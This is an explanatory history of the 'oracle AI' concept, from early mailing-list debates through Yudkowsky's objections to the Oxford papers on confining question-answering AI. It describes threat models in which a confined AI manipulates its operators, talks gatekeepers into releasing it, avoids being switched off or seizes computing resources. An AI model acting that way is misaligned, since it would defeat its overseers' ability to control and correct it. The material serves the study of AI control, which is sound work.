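# Oracular AI: how question-answering systems came to be seen as the first stage of advanced AI

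## What an oracle AI is and what "oracular AI" means

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea is part of a debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and how to keep it safe. Many people saw an oracle as a cautious way to start, because it might explain how to make a better battery, but humans would still decide whether to make one. Writers took the idea up again after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Such chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Like an oracle AI, they reply in words when asked a question. Some writers called them oracles and treated them as the first stage on the way to machines that act by themselves.

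### The basic terms

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The name probably comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though EA Forum's *Oracle AI* says only that it "apparently" does. Answering is also an act, so the definition limits how the system can affect the world but not how much. An answer that a government follows can change more than a robot can. As a reader of Arbital's *Oracle* pointed out, the word has a different meaning in computability theory, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given problem, possibly one that no computer could solve.

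Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI more capable than humans whose goals reliably include what humans value. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes such a system as one that works out the consequences of its acts, cares about the ones that people care about, and avoids plans whose results they would reject. "Friendly" therefore describes a system's goals and "oracle" describes how it acts, so a system could be both. Yudkowsky thought a safe oracle would also have to be Friendly. In the discussion under his essay, he wrote that the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", since building one still requires all of the theoretical work.

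Two more terms, "genie" and "sovereign", come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) gives his definitions in *Superintelligence 15*, a summary for an online reading group. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-term. A sovereign need not be a ruler. Grace notes that an AI with an office job and no ambition to control the world would count as one.

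Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, describes sovereigns as acting on their own goals. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the nearest equivalent as a kind of Friendly AI, the hardest kind to build, which should neither need nor accept further direction. Its designers would choose its goals with great care, and the goals would be "its own" in the sense that nobody would revise them afterwards by giving orders.

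A tool AI is software that computes and displays results but does not act on them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term, and LessWrong's *Tool AI* repeats his example of Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. An agent, such as a genie or a sovereign, chooses and takes actions to bring about an outcome. According to Bostrom, a builder could make an oracle either as a tool without goals or as a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer.

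### One request, four systems

Suppose a health ministry wants a cure for a disease.

With a tool, the ministry's researchers make most of the decisions. They supply the data and say what counts as a good drug. The software scores a few million molecules and displays the ranking, and the researchers pick a molecule, make it and test it. If they dislike the ranking, they change the criteria and run the software again.

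Someone using an oracle types "How can we cure this disease?" and gets back a description of a compound, a way to make it, and perhaps the design of a trial. Humans still do all the laboratory work and can ignore the answer. But the oracle has decided more than the tool did, because a question this open has many true answers and the oracle chose which to mention. Yudkowsky asks whether such a machine cares about the consequences of its answers as the questioner does, enough to give warning if something of value would be lost. If the compound causes blindness in one patient in fifty, a Friendly oracle would mention it even if nobody had asked, while an oracle without that concern might not.

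With a genie, the ministry would give an order for the same job instead of asking a question. The genie would choose the method and carry it out by ordering chemicals, running the laboratory robots and arranging the trial, and then it would stop. Humans would still choose the goal, so much would depend on how the order described it. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats the genie as a system for orders of limited scope, which can be completed with bounded effort and resources. The version of that article on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, uses nearly this example. The genie's designers would have to convey what "cure cancer" means, including that the patients should survive. They would also have to ensure that the value of completing the task did not keep rising as the system put in more effort. Otherwise the genie would have a reason to continue after the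 cure worked, using ever more resources to make success slightly more certain.

A genie can give its users more say by asking them questions before and during the task. Bostrom also suggests a preview, in which the genie describes what it is about to do. Grace doubts that previews help in the cases that matter most, because a large plan has to be reduced to a short summary, and a genie that misunderstands human values does not know which details to include. The preview works only if the genie already suspects that some feature of the plan might bother people.

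Humans decide once what a sovereign should aim for, and it then acts without being asked. A sovereign with the aim of improving human health might notice the disease, rank it above others, develop the cure, distribute it and move on to the next problem.

Grace places these types on two scales: goal-directedness, the extent to which a system acts on preferences rather than just reacting or following rules, and oversight, the degree to which humans keep a say in what it does. She regards the two as rough substitutes, because a machine that directs itself less needs more direction from someone else. But a system can have little of either. Her example is a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes good popular science books, unsupervised and without pursuing any particular outcome.

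The types overlap. Arbital reasonably classes oracles as genies, because answering a question is also a task of limited scope. A genie that is only ever ordered to write reports does an oracle's work, and if the ministry carries out every instruction that its oracle prints, the two together amount to a slow genie. Bostrom accepts that each type could more or less emulate the others, so in his view they do not differ in what they could ultimately achieve. Ordinary software is also hard to classify. One member of Grace's reading group classed pocket calculators and Google's search engine as oracles, industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as genies, and self-driving cars as sovereigns, but Karnofsky had used a navigation program as his model of a tool.

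### Three uses of "oracular"

The adjective "oracular" has three meanings in writing about AI, and authors seldom say which one they intend.

In the debate about superintelligence, "oracle AI" describes a design for a machine that nobody has built. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of that debate took place, reports a classification that Luke Muehlhauser published from a draft by Daniel Dewey. "True Oracular AIs" are agents whose only goal is to supply the information people ask for. "Oracular non-AIs" have no goals and simply compute outputs from inputs. They can be advisors, which answer the question of what people ought to do; question-answerers, which respond to any question they receive; or predictors, which take a body of data and assign probabilities to what data might come next. Language models fit the last type fairly closely.

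The word "oracular" can also name a stage in AI development. Someone who calls present chatbots oracular in this sense means that they mostly answer questions and do not yet act, and that systems of another kind will follow. The word then describes what a product does at some date, and the limit need not be a safety measure. The designers of a superintelligent oracle would forbid it to act, whereas a chatbot may not act only because its maker has not yet connected it to anything, which an update could change.

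"Oracular" can also describe a manner of answering and of listening to answers, one that doctors were complaining about long before chatbots. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) looked back on the 1970s enthusiasm for medical expert programs and blamed the programs' failure to catch on partly on an over-ambitious model of diagnostic support. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes how the redesign of one such program, Internist-1, into a successor called QMR put this criticism into practice. QMR was meant to be much more interactive, with the user in control. The complaint was about the division of work between a physician and a machine that delivers verdicts, and had nothing to do with superintelligence.

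Writers on chatbots have made the same complaint about users. *The Oracular Posture*, an entry in You On AI's online guide, contrasts a petitioner, who wants a pronouncement, with an inquirer, who wants to find something out, though both may type the same words into the same program. A columnist in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick called ChatGPT modern civilisation's "very own oracle", compared it with the Pythia at Delphi, and asked whether the ancient oracles had been reliable.

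People often apply an argument about one of these things to another. *Random thoughts on ChatGPT* (2023), a blog post written in the weeks after the chatbot's release, is a mild example. It introduces Bostrom's oracle as arguably the safest advanced AI anyone could build, warns that such a system might still talk people into things, and repeats his precautions, the first of which is to limit how often humans interact with it. Bostrom meant that advice for people controlling a superintelligence that might have aims of its own, since fewer conversations would give it fewer chances to influence them. OpenAI had already opened ChatGPT to the public, which ruled out that precaution, and a fairly weak system gave little reason for it anyway. The worry about persuasion applies better to ChatGPT, because people do act on what chatbots tell them.

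The vast number of questions chatbots have answered is little evidence that a superintelligent oracle would be harmless. Yudkowsky's objection to oracles rests on how powerful a process has to be to find superhuman answers, and chatbots are much weaker systems. Manipulation by an oracle is also a different problem from deference to it. LessWrong's entry warns that an oracle could exploit its users' psychological weaknesses, which presupposes a system with something to gain. But even a program without any goals can cause harm through deference, as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis because the computer produced it.

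### A forecast and a plan

A stage scheme orders AI systems in successive phases. In the simplest, systems that answer questions come first, then systems that carry out tasks, and finally systems that pursue their own aims. Named schemes of this type became common from 2023 onwards. Their phases closely match Bostrom's oracle, genie and sovereign, but his chapter gave no timetable for these types. He compared them as different approaches to the control problem, the problem of keeping a superintelligence from doing what its makers do not want, and so he assumed that a builder could choose among them. A stage scheme depends on there being a period when builders can make question-answerers but cannot yet make the other types, or at least not well. Bostrom gives some reason to expect that period to be short, since on his view whoever can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable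 AI.

"Oracles first" can also be either a forecast that question-answerers will arrive before the other types, or a plan to build them first and make them safe before going further. Both readings already appear in the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*. One reader raised the plan, asking Yudkowsky whether it would be worthwhile, as a safety measure, to make the first Friendly AI an oracle. Another offered only a forecast. He thought an oracle that predicts the next observations from past ones was likelier to come first than one that answers questions.

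The forecast that oracles will come first and the plan to build them first can each be right without the other. Question-answerers might come first merely because text is cheap to collect, while nobody uses the time before agents arrive to make anything safer. Or agents might come first, even though it could have been wiser to wait. Release dates are therefore good evidence about the forecast but poor evidence about the plan, which depends on how much danger building oracles first would remove. Even as evidence about the forecast, the dates need careful interpretation, because a forecast can be self-fulfilling, as when companies rush to build agents because everyone has told them that agents come next.

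The plan also requires oracles to be easier to make safe than agents, and the evidence for this is only moderately encouraging. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unrestricted AIs. Bostrom adds in his book that a tyrant could also use an oracle that works perfectly, whereas a sovereign with good aims would not depend on any one person's decency. The oracle must also be useful enough to help with whatever comes after it. Arbital gives the example of a machine that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. It might be possible to build this machine safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

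Other developers also have to hold back in the meantime. An oracle keeps humans in the loop, which takes labour and time, and Grace thought closely supervised systems might take too much of both to compete with autonomous ones. In 2008, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had argued that whoever insisted on an oracle would probably be overrun by an army of robots that somebody else had built. Someone replied that Friendly AI is doomed anyway if researchers will not cooperate, and that if they will, they can agree to build only oracles as easily as they can agree to anything else. A third reader doubted that anyone could say in advance which researchers would have to join the agreement.

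## 2001–2008: The question-answering machine enters the Friendly AI debate

The nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out Yudkowsky's early thinking on how to give an AI good goals. The Singularity Institute, a small organisation that employed him, launched version 1.0 on 15 June that year as background to a set of guidelines for AI developers. The guidelines recommended design features, including some that developers might soon have to adopt so that early systems stayed compatible with later ones. Developers would therefore have to start working to get an AI's goals right long before they had a powerful AI.

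In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, a post to SL4, an email list about superintelligence and the far future, Michael Wilson (2004) suggested how hard that might be. The designers of an AI that has to settle conflicts between different minds would need to define what makes a mind matter morally. Otherwise, he joked, a person would have the same rights as a toaster with equal processing power. He thought a Friendly AI of the 2001 type would need this definition in such detail that perhaps nobody could write it.

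Yudkowsky had meanwhile proposed that the AI should work out the details itself. In his scheme, first called collective volition and later coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and would act on the result. Wilson thought this might let designers start with a rough definition, but he saw a new danger. The AI would model a wiser version of each person and take that version's advice. If the modelling removed something the person valued, the person might be unable to notice and the wiser version might not mention it. He suspected that the programmers would need to do many trial runs and give feedback after each.

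A machine that only answers questions seemed to need much simpler goals. Its designers would have to specify what an answer is and what the machine may do to find one, but they would not have to say which minds count or predict what a wiser humanity would want.

People had thought of consulting a superintelligence before. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), has several entries for the statistician I. J. Good. In 1982 Good observed that 2,500 years of philosophy had come nowhere near solving the problems that an ethical machine raises. He suggested that one approach was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

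Good had also seen why such advice might be dangerous. In 1970 he described how a machine could stop people from cutting off its power. It could start by recommending who should operate it, advising that they be paid well, and picking older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

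### The SL4 exchange of December 2005

In December 2005, during an SL4 discussion of "passive AI", Wilson remarked that the proposal resembled Bostrom's preferred option of building an "Oracle". He said he had been studying ways to build one, and that it was harder than it looked but still much easier than any of Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI. Bostrom (2005) quoted and answered these remarks in *Re: Passive AI* on 11 December.

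Wilson still thought an oracle would be tremendously dangerous. If someone asks it for a plan and then carries the plan out, the machine is reshaping the world through that person. Its designers then face much the same problem as the designers of a Friendly AI, how to make the machine understand what people intend, but they have made no direct effort to solve it. If someone asks how to end a famine and the oracle returns a plan that works by means the asker would have hated, the harm can be prevented only if the asker catches the problem when reading the plan.

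Wilson was harsher about access. He understood Bostrom to favour making an oracle generally available, or at least letting the public know of it and experts use it. He called this "hopelessly naive", predicting that some fool would soon ask how to build a self-improving AI that served his personal goals. But Wilson thought an oracle built in secret by sufficiently moral and cautious researchers would probably reduce the risks of a Friendly AI project.

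Bostrom began by saying that "preferred option" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion. He wrote that the right to ask questions would obviously have to be limited, so that a terrorist could not ask for the best way to destroy the world. He added that putting the right people in charge of the questions might be difficult, but that this problem was not specific to oracles. The first group to build a general AI might be the Singularity Institute, the Pentagon or the United Nations, and he wanted to know what any such group should build.

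Bostrom argued for an oracle because its goal seemed easier to specify than that of a machine told to remake the world according to humanity's extrapolated volition. Designers would tell the oracle to answer questions, subject to simple constraints on what it may change in the world while doing so. His sample instruction was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print the result on ten pages.

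Each limit in this instruction blocks a particular way a question-answerer could go wrong. More computing power usually gives more accurate answers, so a machine whose only goal was accuracy would have a reason to seize other computers. In the extreme case, which Bostrom calls a rather crude type of failure, it would turn the whole universe into computing hardware. The limit to fixed circuits rules out such a takeover, and the five-second limit leaves no time for it. The limit to fixed sources of information stops the machine from experimenting on the world to improve its answer.

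The ten-page limit does not restrict the answer's content. At 500 words a page, it allows 5,000 words, enough for a poison recipe or a persuasive case for removing the limits. The demand for accuracy offers limited protection, because a poison recipe can be accurate. The restriction to certain circuits is ambiguous, since electrons moving in a circuit also give off radio waves, and the instruction does not specify whether sending a signal this way would count as computing or as acting on the world. Bostrom knew that he had only a sketch, and he made the whole proposal conditional on someone finding safe rules against such failures.

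He then explained that, if those rules existed, people could ask the oracle for drugs to cure cancer or for the best way to develop more ambitious AI. It seemed better to him to ask a superintelligence what would happen if people did various things than to launch a world-changing AI immediately and hope. This scheme already put the oracle first and more powerful systems later, with the oracle's advice making the later steps safer. Bostrom proposed it as a plan and did not predict that developers would follow this order, or that they would find oracles easier to build in any respect except specifying the goal.

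Bostrom admitted that an unwise asker might ask dangerous questions, but replied that the same person would presumably otherwise build an unsafe world-changing AI directly. He added that it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a Friendly AI. This reply works only for a group that already has the means to build a superintelligence. Wilson was worried about people who could never build one but had been given access to an oracle. A terrorist with no programmers or computers, for example, would gain a great deal from a machine that answers his questions. Bostrom's case therefore depends heavily on strict control over access, and he left open who should exercise it.

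Bostrom also mentioned the "Last Judge problem", which comes from Yudkowsky's scheme for extrapolated volition. A last judge looks at the future that the AI is about to bring about and can veto it, which places great responsibility on one person. Bostrom thought that people conscientious enough to worry about this could ask the oracle how to deal with it. They could also use an oracle without becoming a last judge, for example if they only wanted a drug.

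### Who named it

LessWrong's entry on oracle AI credits Bostrom with the name, without the qualification in the EA Forum's entry. Wilson's message is better evidence than either entry because he wrote it at the time and Bostrom is known to have read it. Bostrom objected to the phrase "preferred option" but didn't dispute the name or the credit.

The message is probably not the first use of the name. Wilson referred to Bostrom's oracle as an existing proposal and had a definite idea of who would be allowed to use it, so Bostrom must have put the proposal to him or to others before December 2005. Bostrom may have done so in person. In his post of October 2004, Wilson told Bostrom that he hoped to attend Bostrom's presentation at an event called ExtroBritannia the following weekend. There is no evidence that the talk dealt with oracles, but the two men had chances to exchange ideas away from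 the list.

Someone else may have used the word "oracle" earlier. Ideas later associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky first came up in hundreds of discussions on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. According to lukeprog, the subscribers had agreed to keep the list's early years private, so an earlier use could be in messages that the public cannot read.

In the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness* in 2008, Yudkowsky also wrote that Bostrom thought the concept might be important. For that reason, Yudkowsky reconsidered it "every year or so" to ask how much safety it would provide. He added that Bostrom was one of the few people he did not disagree with lightly. These comments and Wilson's message make it likely that the name came from Bostrom and that he did more than anyone else to make Friendly AI researchers take the design seriously.

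Several people probably came up with the oracle separately, since it is a natural idea for anyone who worries about what a powerful machine might do. Yudkowsky wrote of people who "reinvent" it, and in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* Armstrong called it a solution that people often propose.

### Yudkowsky's reply: answering takes goals

Yudkowsky published *Dreams of Friendliness* on 31 August 2008, the day after an essay on why simple recipes for a nice AI fail. One such recipe was to reward an AI whenever people smile, but a superintelligence might earn that reward by wiring people's faces into smiles. He thought the oracle was another proposal of this type. He wrote that people who reinvented it usually began by saying that it would not need to be Friendly, because it would not need any goals and would just answer questions.

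Yudkowsky replied that a machine must do a great deal of work to give superhuman answers, and that something has to direct this work. The machine must decide what to learn, extract what matters from its data, and choose an answer from all the responses it could give. It must also have improved its own code until it could do all this. Very few arrangements of a computer's memory would do these things, so any process that finds one has to hit a very small target. Yudkowsky calls such a process optimisation, and he measures its power by how small a target it can hit in how large a space.

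A 100-character reply written with 26 letters and a space can take 27¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹⁴³. Even if a billion of those were good answers to some question, a random guess would succeed about once in 10¹³⁴ attempts, which is about as likely as correctly calling 445 coin tosses in a row.

Yudkowsky argued that people overlook this work because they judge by how answering feels. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" does not feel that he has pursued a goal. But he had to want to answer, he had learned as a child to turn his head, and he had earlier bought a watch. He doesn't notice any of this when he answers, so answering seems like something a machine could do without wanting anything.

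The calculation shows that an oracle has to search very effectively, but not that it would have the preferences about the outside world that would make it dangerous. A chess program also picks a good move out of an enormous number of possible games, without trying to acquire a bigger computer. Yudkowsky connected the search with the danger by adding that the goal of answering would lead to further goals, such as gathering information and improving the oracle's own code. Bostrom's sample instruction of 2005 was meant to block these further goals. One of Yudkowsky's readers likewise suggested a machine that only finds relationships in data, with humans making any improvements to it.

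Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pressed this point hardest. He imagined a machine that combines the data it receives into one huge probability distribution. People would use it to look up, for instance, how likely one event is if another happens. The machine would update its probabilities and halt, without trying to obtain anything. Legg compared it to GZIP, a common file-compression program, running on an absurdly large computer. Compression is closely related to prediction because a program that can predict what comes next in a file can store the file in less space.

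Yudkowsky answered that a machine of superhuman ability would have to invent and run programs that model its surroundings. If someone asked it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, its model might include a working unfriendly AI. If it searched all possible programs for good predictors, the best one it found might itself be a dangerous AI, or might have improved its predictions by taking over other people's computers. He was "extremely doubtful" of any superintelligence whose safety came from being passive.

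Legg accepted that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, but he had in mind something simpler, a large version of an established statistical method for predicting sequences. Yudkowsky asked whether it could discover Newton's laws, and said that if it couldn't, it fell far short of an oracle. Legg guessed that the basic method could not, although a more elaborate version might make predictions that approximated the laws' effects. He thought such a machine could still be useful, for example in predicting financial markets. By this point the two were disagreeing less about safety than about how much a passive machine could do. Legg's design avoided the programs that worried Yudkowsky by giving up some of the ability Yudkowsky required of an oracle.

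Another participant, Vladimir, at first sided with Yudkowsky and argued that forming accurate beliefs is a goal like any other. He later conceded that this argument missed something important, since an ordinary computer can run a complicated program that finds a result nobody knew, which counts as hitting a narrow target, and still be as harmless as a rock. He guessed that a system becomes dangerous when it models the world well enough to treat its own hardware and everything outside it as parts of one computation. Legg found this plausible and thought the line between harmless and dangerous systems might be very thin.

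So Yudkowsky was right that answering questions does not by itself make a machine harmless. He did not show that every machine able to give superhuman answers would pursue aims outside its computer, and his own supporter could not say which machines would. The opposite intuition persisted in Karnofsky and Tallinn's (2011) discussion of the Singularity Institute's work, where Karnofsky saw no reason why a computer that could calculate the results of actions could not simply report them.

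### No effects except answers

Yudkowsky next considered people who accept that an oracle needs goals but want to restrict them. Some suggest sealing the machine in a box, so that it can affect the world only by talking. He answered that humans are not secure systems, and cited his AI-box experiment as evidence that a confined AI could talk people into releasing it. Others suggest telling the machine to have no effects on the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect.

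No physical machine can obey such an order. A spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it. Yudkowsky reckoned that it moves things outside the room by the width of a neutron or so, and small disturbances can grow into large ones, as in the story of the butterfly whose wings cause a hurricane. (A reader replied with an old programmers' legend about a hard drive that shook its way across a room and jammed the only door, so that the staff had to cut a hole to get in.)

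The infinite penalty then leaves the machine with no basis for choosing between actions. If an action has probability *p* of causing some forbidden effect, and the answer is worth *u*, the action's expected value is (1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × (−∞), which is minus infinity whenever *p* is above zero. Since *p* is above zero for everything the machine could do, all its options score the same, and nobody can predict what it will do.

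This argument defeats only the crudest version of the proposal, which Yudkowsky admitted was silly, although he had heard people make it. A finite penalty lets the machine compare actions again. If a good answer is worth 1 and a forbidden effect costs a million, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of the effect scores about 0.999, while an action with a one-in-a-hundred chance scores about −9,999, so the machine would choose the safer one. The butterfly is also less troubling than it seems, because designers could penalise only the effects that the machine can foresee, and it cannot foresee which movement of a disk will cause a storm. Bostrom's 2005 instruction avoids the argument by listing what the machine may use instead of forbidding every effect.

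Yudkowsky had a better objection, which also applies to the improved versions. Someone still has to define a forbidden effect, an answer and a question, and these are human categories. Physics contains no separate rays of effect, as people picture them, that the machine could switch off one at a time. It also contains no objects labelled as the programmers' questions, let alone "the way the programmers meant them". A superintelligence might divide the world up differently from its makers, and might discover parts of it unknown to them, so a rule stated in their categories could mean something else to it. He gave the example of an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because these require the fewest resources to answer.

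Yudkowsky concluded that specifying an oracle's goal is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". Bostrom had claimed only that the goal seems easier to specify than humanity's extrapolated volition. These claims are compatible, and Wilson had expressed a similar view in 2005 when he called the job hard but much easier than the alternatives. Bostrom's instruction uses only a few categories, though they are difficult to define. Specifying extrapolated volition involves the same difficulty in defining "what people meant", and also requires deciding which people count and how to combine their wishes.

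LessWrong users later continued to argue about this comparison. In the discussion under *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, one commenter pointed out that people want much the same thing from their own oracle, even if they would like a rival's oracle to refuse certain questions. This is an advantage over a machine that remakes the world, because people with different values want different results from such a machine. Another commenter asked whose questions it would be safe to answer, and refused to call any oracle safe unless it was already Friendly.

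### The question that only a Friendly AI could answer

Yudkowsky's remaining argument concerned the most useful question anyone could ask an oracle, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" To answer correctly when somebody typed this in English, the oracle would have to know in every detail what "right" means to humans, which is what makes Friendly AI hard. Its designers would have moved the problem to a less obvious place, but they would still have to solve all of it. Yudkowsky called such an oracle "FAI-complete", by analogy with "AI-complete", computer scientists' term for a problem that requires solving the whole of AI.

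Yudkowsky saw little use for the human questioners if the oracle already knew this much, because a machine that knows what people should ask could simply bring about what ought to happen.

The argument is sound if the designers have to supply the knowledge of what is right. But people often build machines to find answers they do not have, such as the factors of a large number. Good's 1982 suggestion depended on the same possibility, that a machine could make progress in ethics where its builders had not. An oracle might also learn what humans consider right as a fact about the world, as it learns chemistry, without adopting those values. Its designers would then need to make it accurate and honest, which is a smaller task than making it good.

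Ethical answers are harder to check than factorizations, which helps Yudkowsky's case. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but nobody can so easily check the code an oracle prints for a supposedly perfect AI. The code may contain a mistake about human values that the askers would discover only after running it, and an oracle that did not care about those values would have no reason to look for such mistakes unless asked. This is a strong reason not to run code from an oracle that nobody has good grounds to trust, but people could ask many questions that are less ambitious.

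One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed that people who had designed a Friendly AI first build an oracle on the same principles and ask it to look for errors in their plans. With luck, an error that would be catastrophic in a machine free to act would be harmless in one that only answers questions, and the oracle could point it out. The idea is close to a plan Bostrom had described on SL4. The reader's proposal assumes that the error does not also spoil the oracle's answers. An oracle with a mistaken idea of human values might approve plans containing the same mistake.

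Yudkowsky wrote, "I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle." In the comments, he described the best possible one, a Friendly oracle that would check the distant effects of its own answers and could refuse to reply. He asked himself once a year whether people who could build such a machine would gain much by making it an oracle rather than an ordinary Friendly AI.

A commenter, pdf23ds, had put this in numbers when he asked whether the restriction would add perhaps "two bits of safety" to the 50 that the theory already provided. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, 50 bits reduce it to about one in a quadrillion, and two more make little difference. But if the theory provides only two bits, the chance of disaster is one in four, and two more bits cut it to one in sixteen. The restriction therefore helps most when designers are unsure that their Friendly AI is really Friendly.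 Yudkowsky's annual question assumed designers who had already solved the hard problems, whereas Bostrom was looking for something to do before then.

### Tim Tyler's two predictions

Two comments by Tim Tyler under the essay bear more directly on the order in which different types of AI would arrive. In one, he forecast that predicting oracles would probably come before question-answering ones. He was replying to another reader, who had imagined somebody asking even a Friendly oracle how to take over the world and receiving a plan that works. Tyler pointed out that putting such a question to a machine that only predicts what it will see next would not be trivial. The comment is missing from an early copy of the discussion, so he probably added it after 2008.

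He gave no reason for expecting predictors first, but there is a good one. A machine that learns to predict can be corrected by comparing each guess with the next observation, while a machine that learns to answer questions needs someone to supply the right answers, or at least to judge the ones it gives. Builders can therefore train a predictor on any large collection of records, but they then have to find a way to ask it questions, for instance by giving it the beginning of a document that would naturally go on to contain the answer.

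In his other comment, from the original 2008 discussion, Tyler warned that an oracle's owners would lose to a rival's robots, and he imagined the losing group's oracle "screaming to be let out of its box". He argued that the weaker an AI's means of acting, the less it can do for its owners, and that an oracle can only give advice, which slow humans then have to carry out. Other commenters credited the warning to him by name.

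A reader objected that an oracle would not scream, because it would not care who won. Tyler replied that this depends on its goals. If it is meant to make as many correct predictions as possible, an invasion that ends with somebody switching it off would defeat that goal. Another reader thought the oracle would not have to care. Its owners would ask how to survive, and it would truthfully advise them to run the enclosed 300,000-line program, which would be an AI that acts.

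Ordinary questions might have the same result. One commenter imagined a farmer who asks how to harvest grain more efficiently and receives the design and software for a robot. As soon as he runs the software, the oracle is acting outside its box. The owners could refuse all answers that contain code, but the oracle would then be useful in fewer and fewer areas. Legg described an even simpler route, in which people notice that their passive predictor would do better if it could collect its own data, and modify it to do so.

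A commenter named Kaj had independently reached the same conclusion as Tyler, and thought it was easier to explain than Yudkowsky's objection. He argued that companies and countries compete, and whoever removes slow humans from the process can act faster. How much faster depends on the work. Suppose an AI needs an hour to produce a plan and humans need nine hours to check it. In share trading, a rival who skips the check finishes ten times sooner. In drug development, the plan might be followed by three months of laboratory work, so the rival saves only nine hours over three months, unless machines can also speed up the laboratory work.

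Tyler and Kaj may have been too quick to assume that competitors would want to give up control. One reader asked what use efficiency is to a company president who has just handed the company to a machine. Another pointed out that aircraft still carry human pilots as well as autopilots. Both replies assume that people can see how much control they are giving up. Legg's example suggests they might not, because his users make only a small change to get better predictions and find afterwards that their machine is no longer passive.

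## 2010–2012: Oracle, tool or agent?

Until about 2010, people argued about question-answering machines mostly on mailing lists and blogs. Then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, began writing about oracles for an academic audience. Around the same time, Karnofsky was deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. He pressed its supporters on the point Legg had raised in 2008, that a very capable program might not need goals.

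### The Oxford papers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box* in the journal Minds and Machines in 2012. A shorter paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, came out in 2013, but Armstrong probably wrote it at about the same time, since he cites the longer paper with the date 2011. The manuscript doesn't name its author, but the writer calls the longer work "our paper" and thanks Sandberg and Bostrom, so it must be Armstrong.

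In the shorter paper he defines an oracle as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can contact only through text messages. This is narrower than the definition in the longer paper, which limits the machine to answering questions but does not confine it. He contrasts oracles with genies and sovereigns, so Bostrom's three types were in use well before his 2014 book. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, listed all three in a May 2011 email and credited them to Bostrom's "upcoming book".

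Armstrong thought an oracle only looked harmless. Its most dangerous ability would be social engineering, the security term for gaining access to something by manipulating the people who guard it. He cited Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release him, although each stood to gain $10 by refusing. The games show that some people who intend to refuse can be persuaded, but five games are weak evidence about machines. Armstrong added that decent gatekeepers would be no safer than greedy ones, because an oracle could offer them a world without poverty or disease.

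An oracle might also hand over a brilliant invention with a harmful feature that nobody could detect. Or it might become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off. Its owners could use it selfishly, and some answers would be dangerous for anyone to have. Dependence and misuse would remain dangers even if Legg was right that a predictor can be entirely passive.

Armstrong still argued that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts, because even groups with opposed values would want the same thing from an oracle. He suggested measuring the difference in difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. A full description of a group's values would be very long, and an oracle's designers could leave it out. By this measure, he thought safe general AI was "many orders of magnitude harder" than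 a safe oracle.

The measure is a poor guide to how hard the engineering would be. "Tell the truth" is a short instruction, but nobody knew how to make a superintelligence follow it. Armstrong admits later in the paper that specifying a safe goal for an oracle is not much simpler than solving the whole Friendly AI problem, and that anyone who managed it could most likely build a Friendly AI without restricting it to answering questions. His case for oracles therefore depends on what happens when the goal is slightly wrong. Designers can add precautions to an oracle that would make no sense for a machine whose job is to act.

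He found his review of those precautions "generally discouraging", which he blamed on how little work anyone had done on them. He still wanted researchers to direct work on highly intelligent AI towards oracles. The longer paper drew a cautious conclusion and warned that even an AI limited in this way would remain potentially dangerous.

### A program that predicts and prints

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on the blog of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but said he was open to changing his mind.

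On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute by telephone with Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn's (2011) *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* contains the transcript and the emails that followed, up to 24 June. Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they imagined. He found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened, and he did not comment on oracles.

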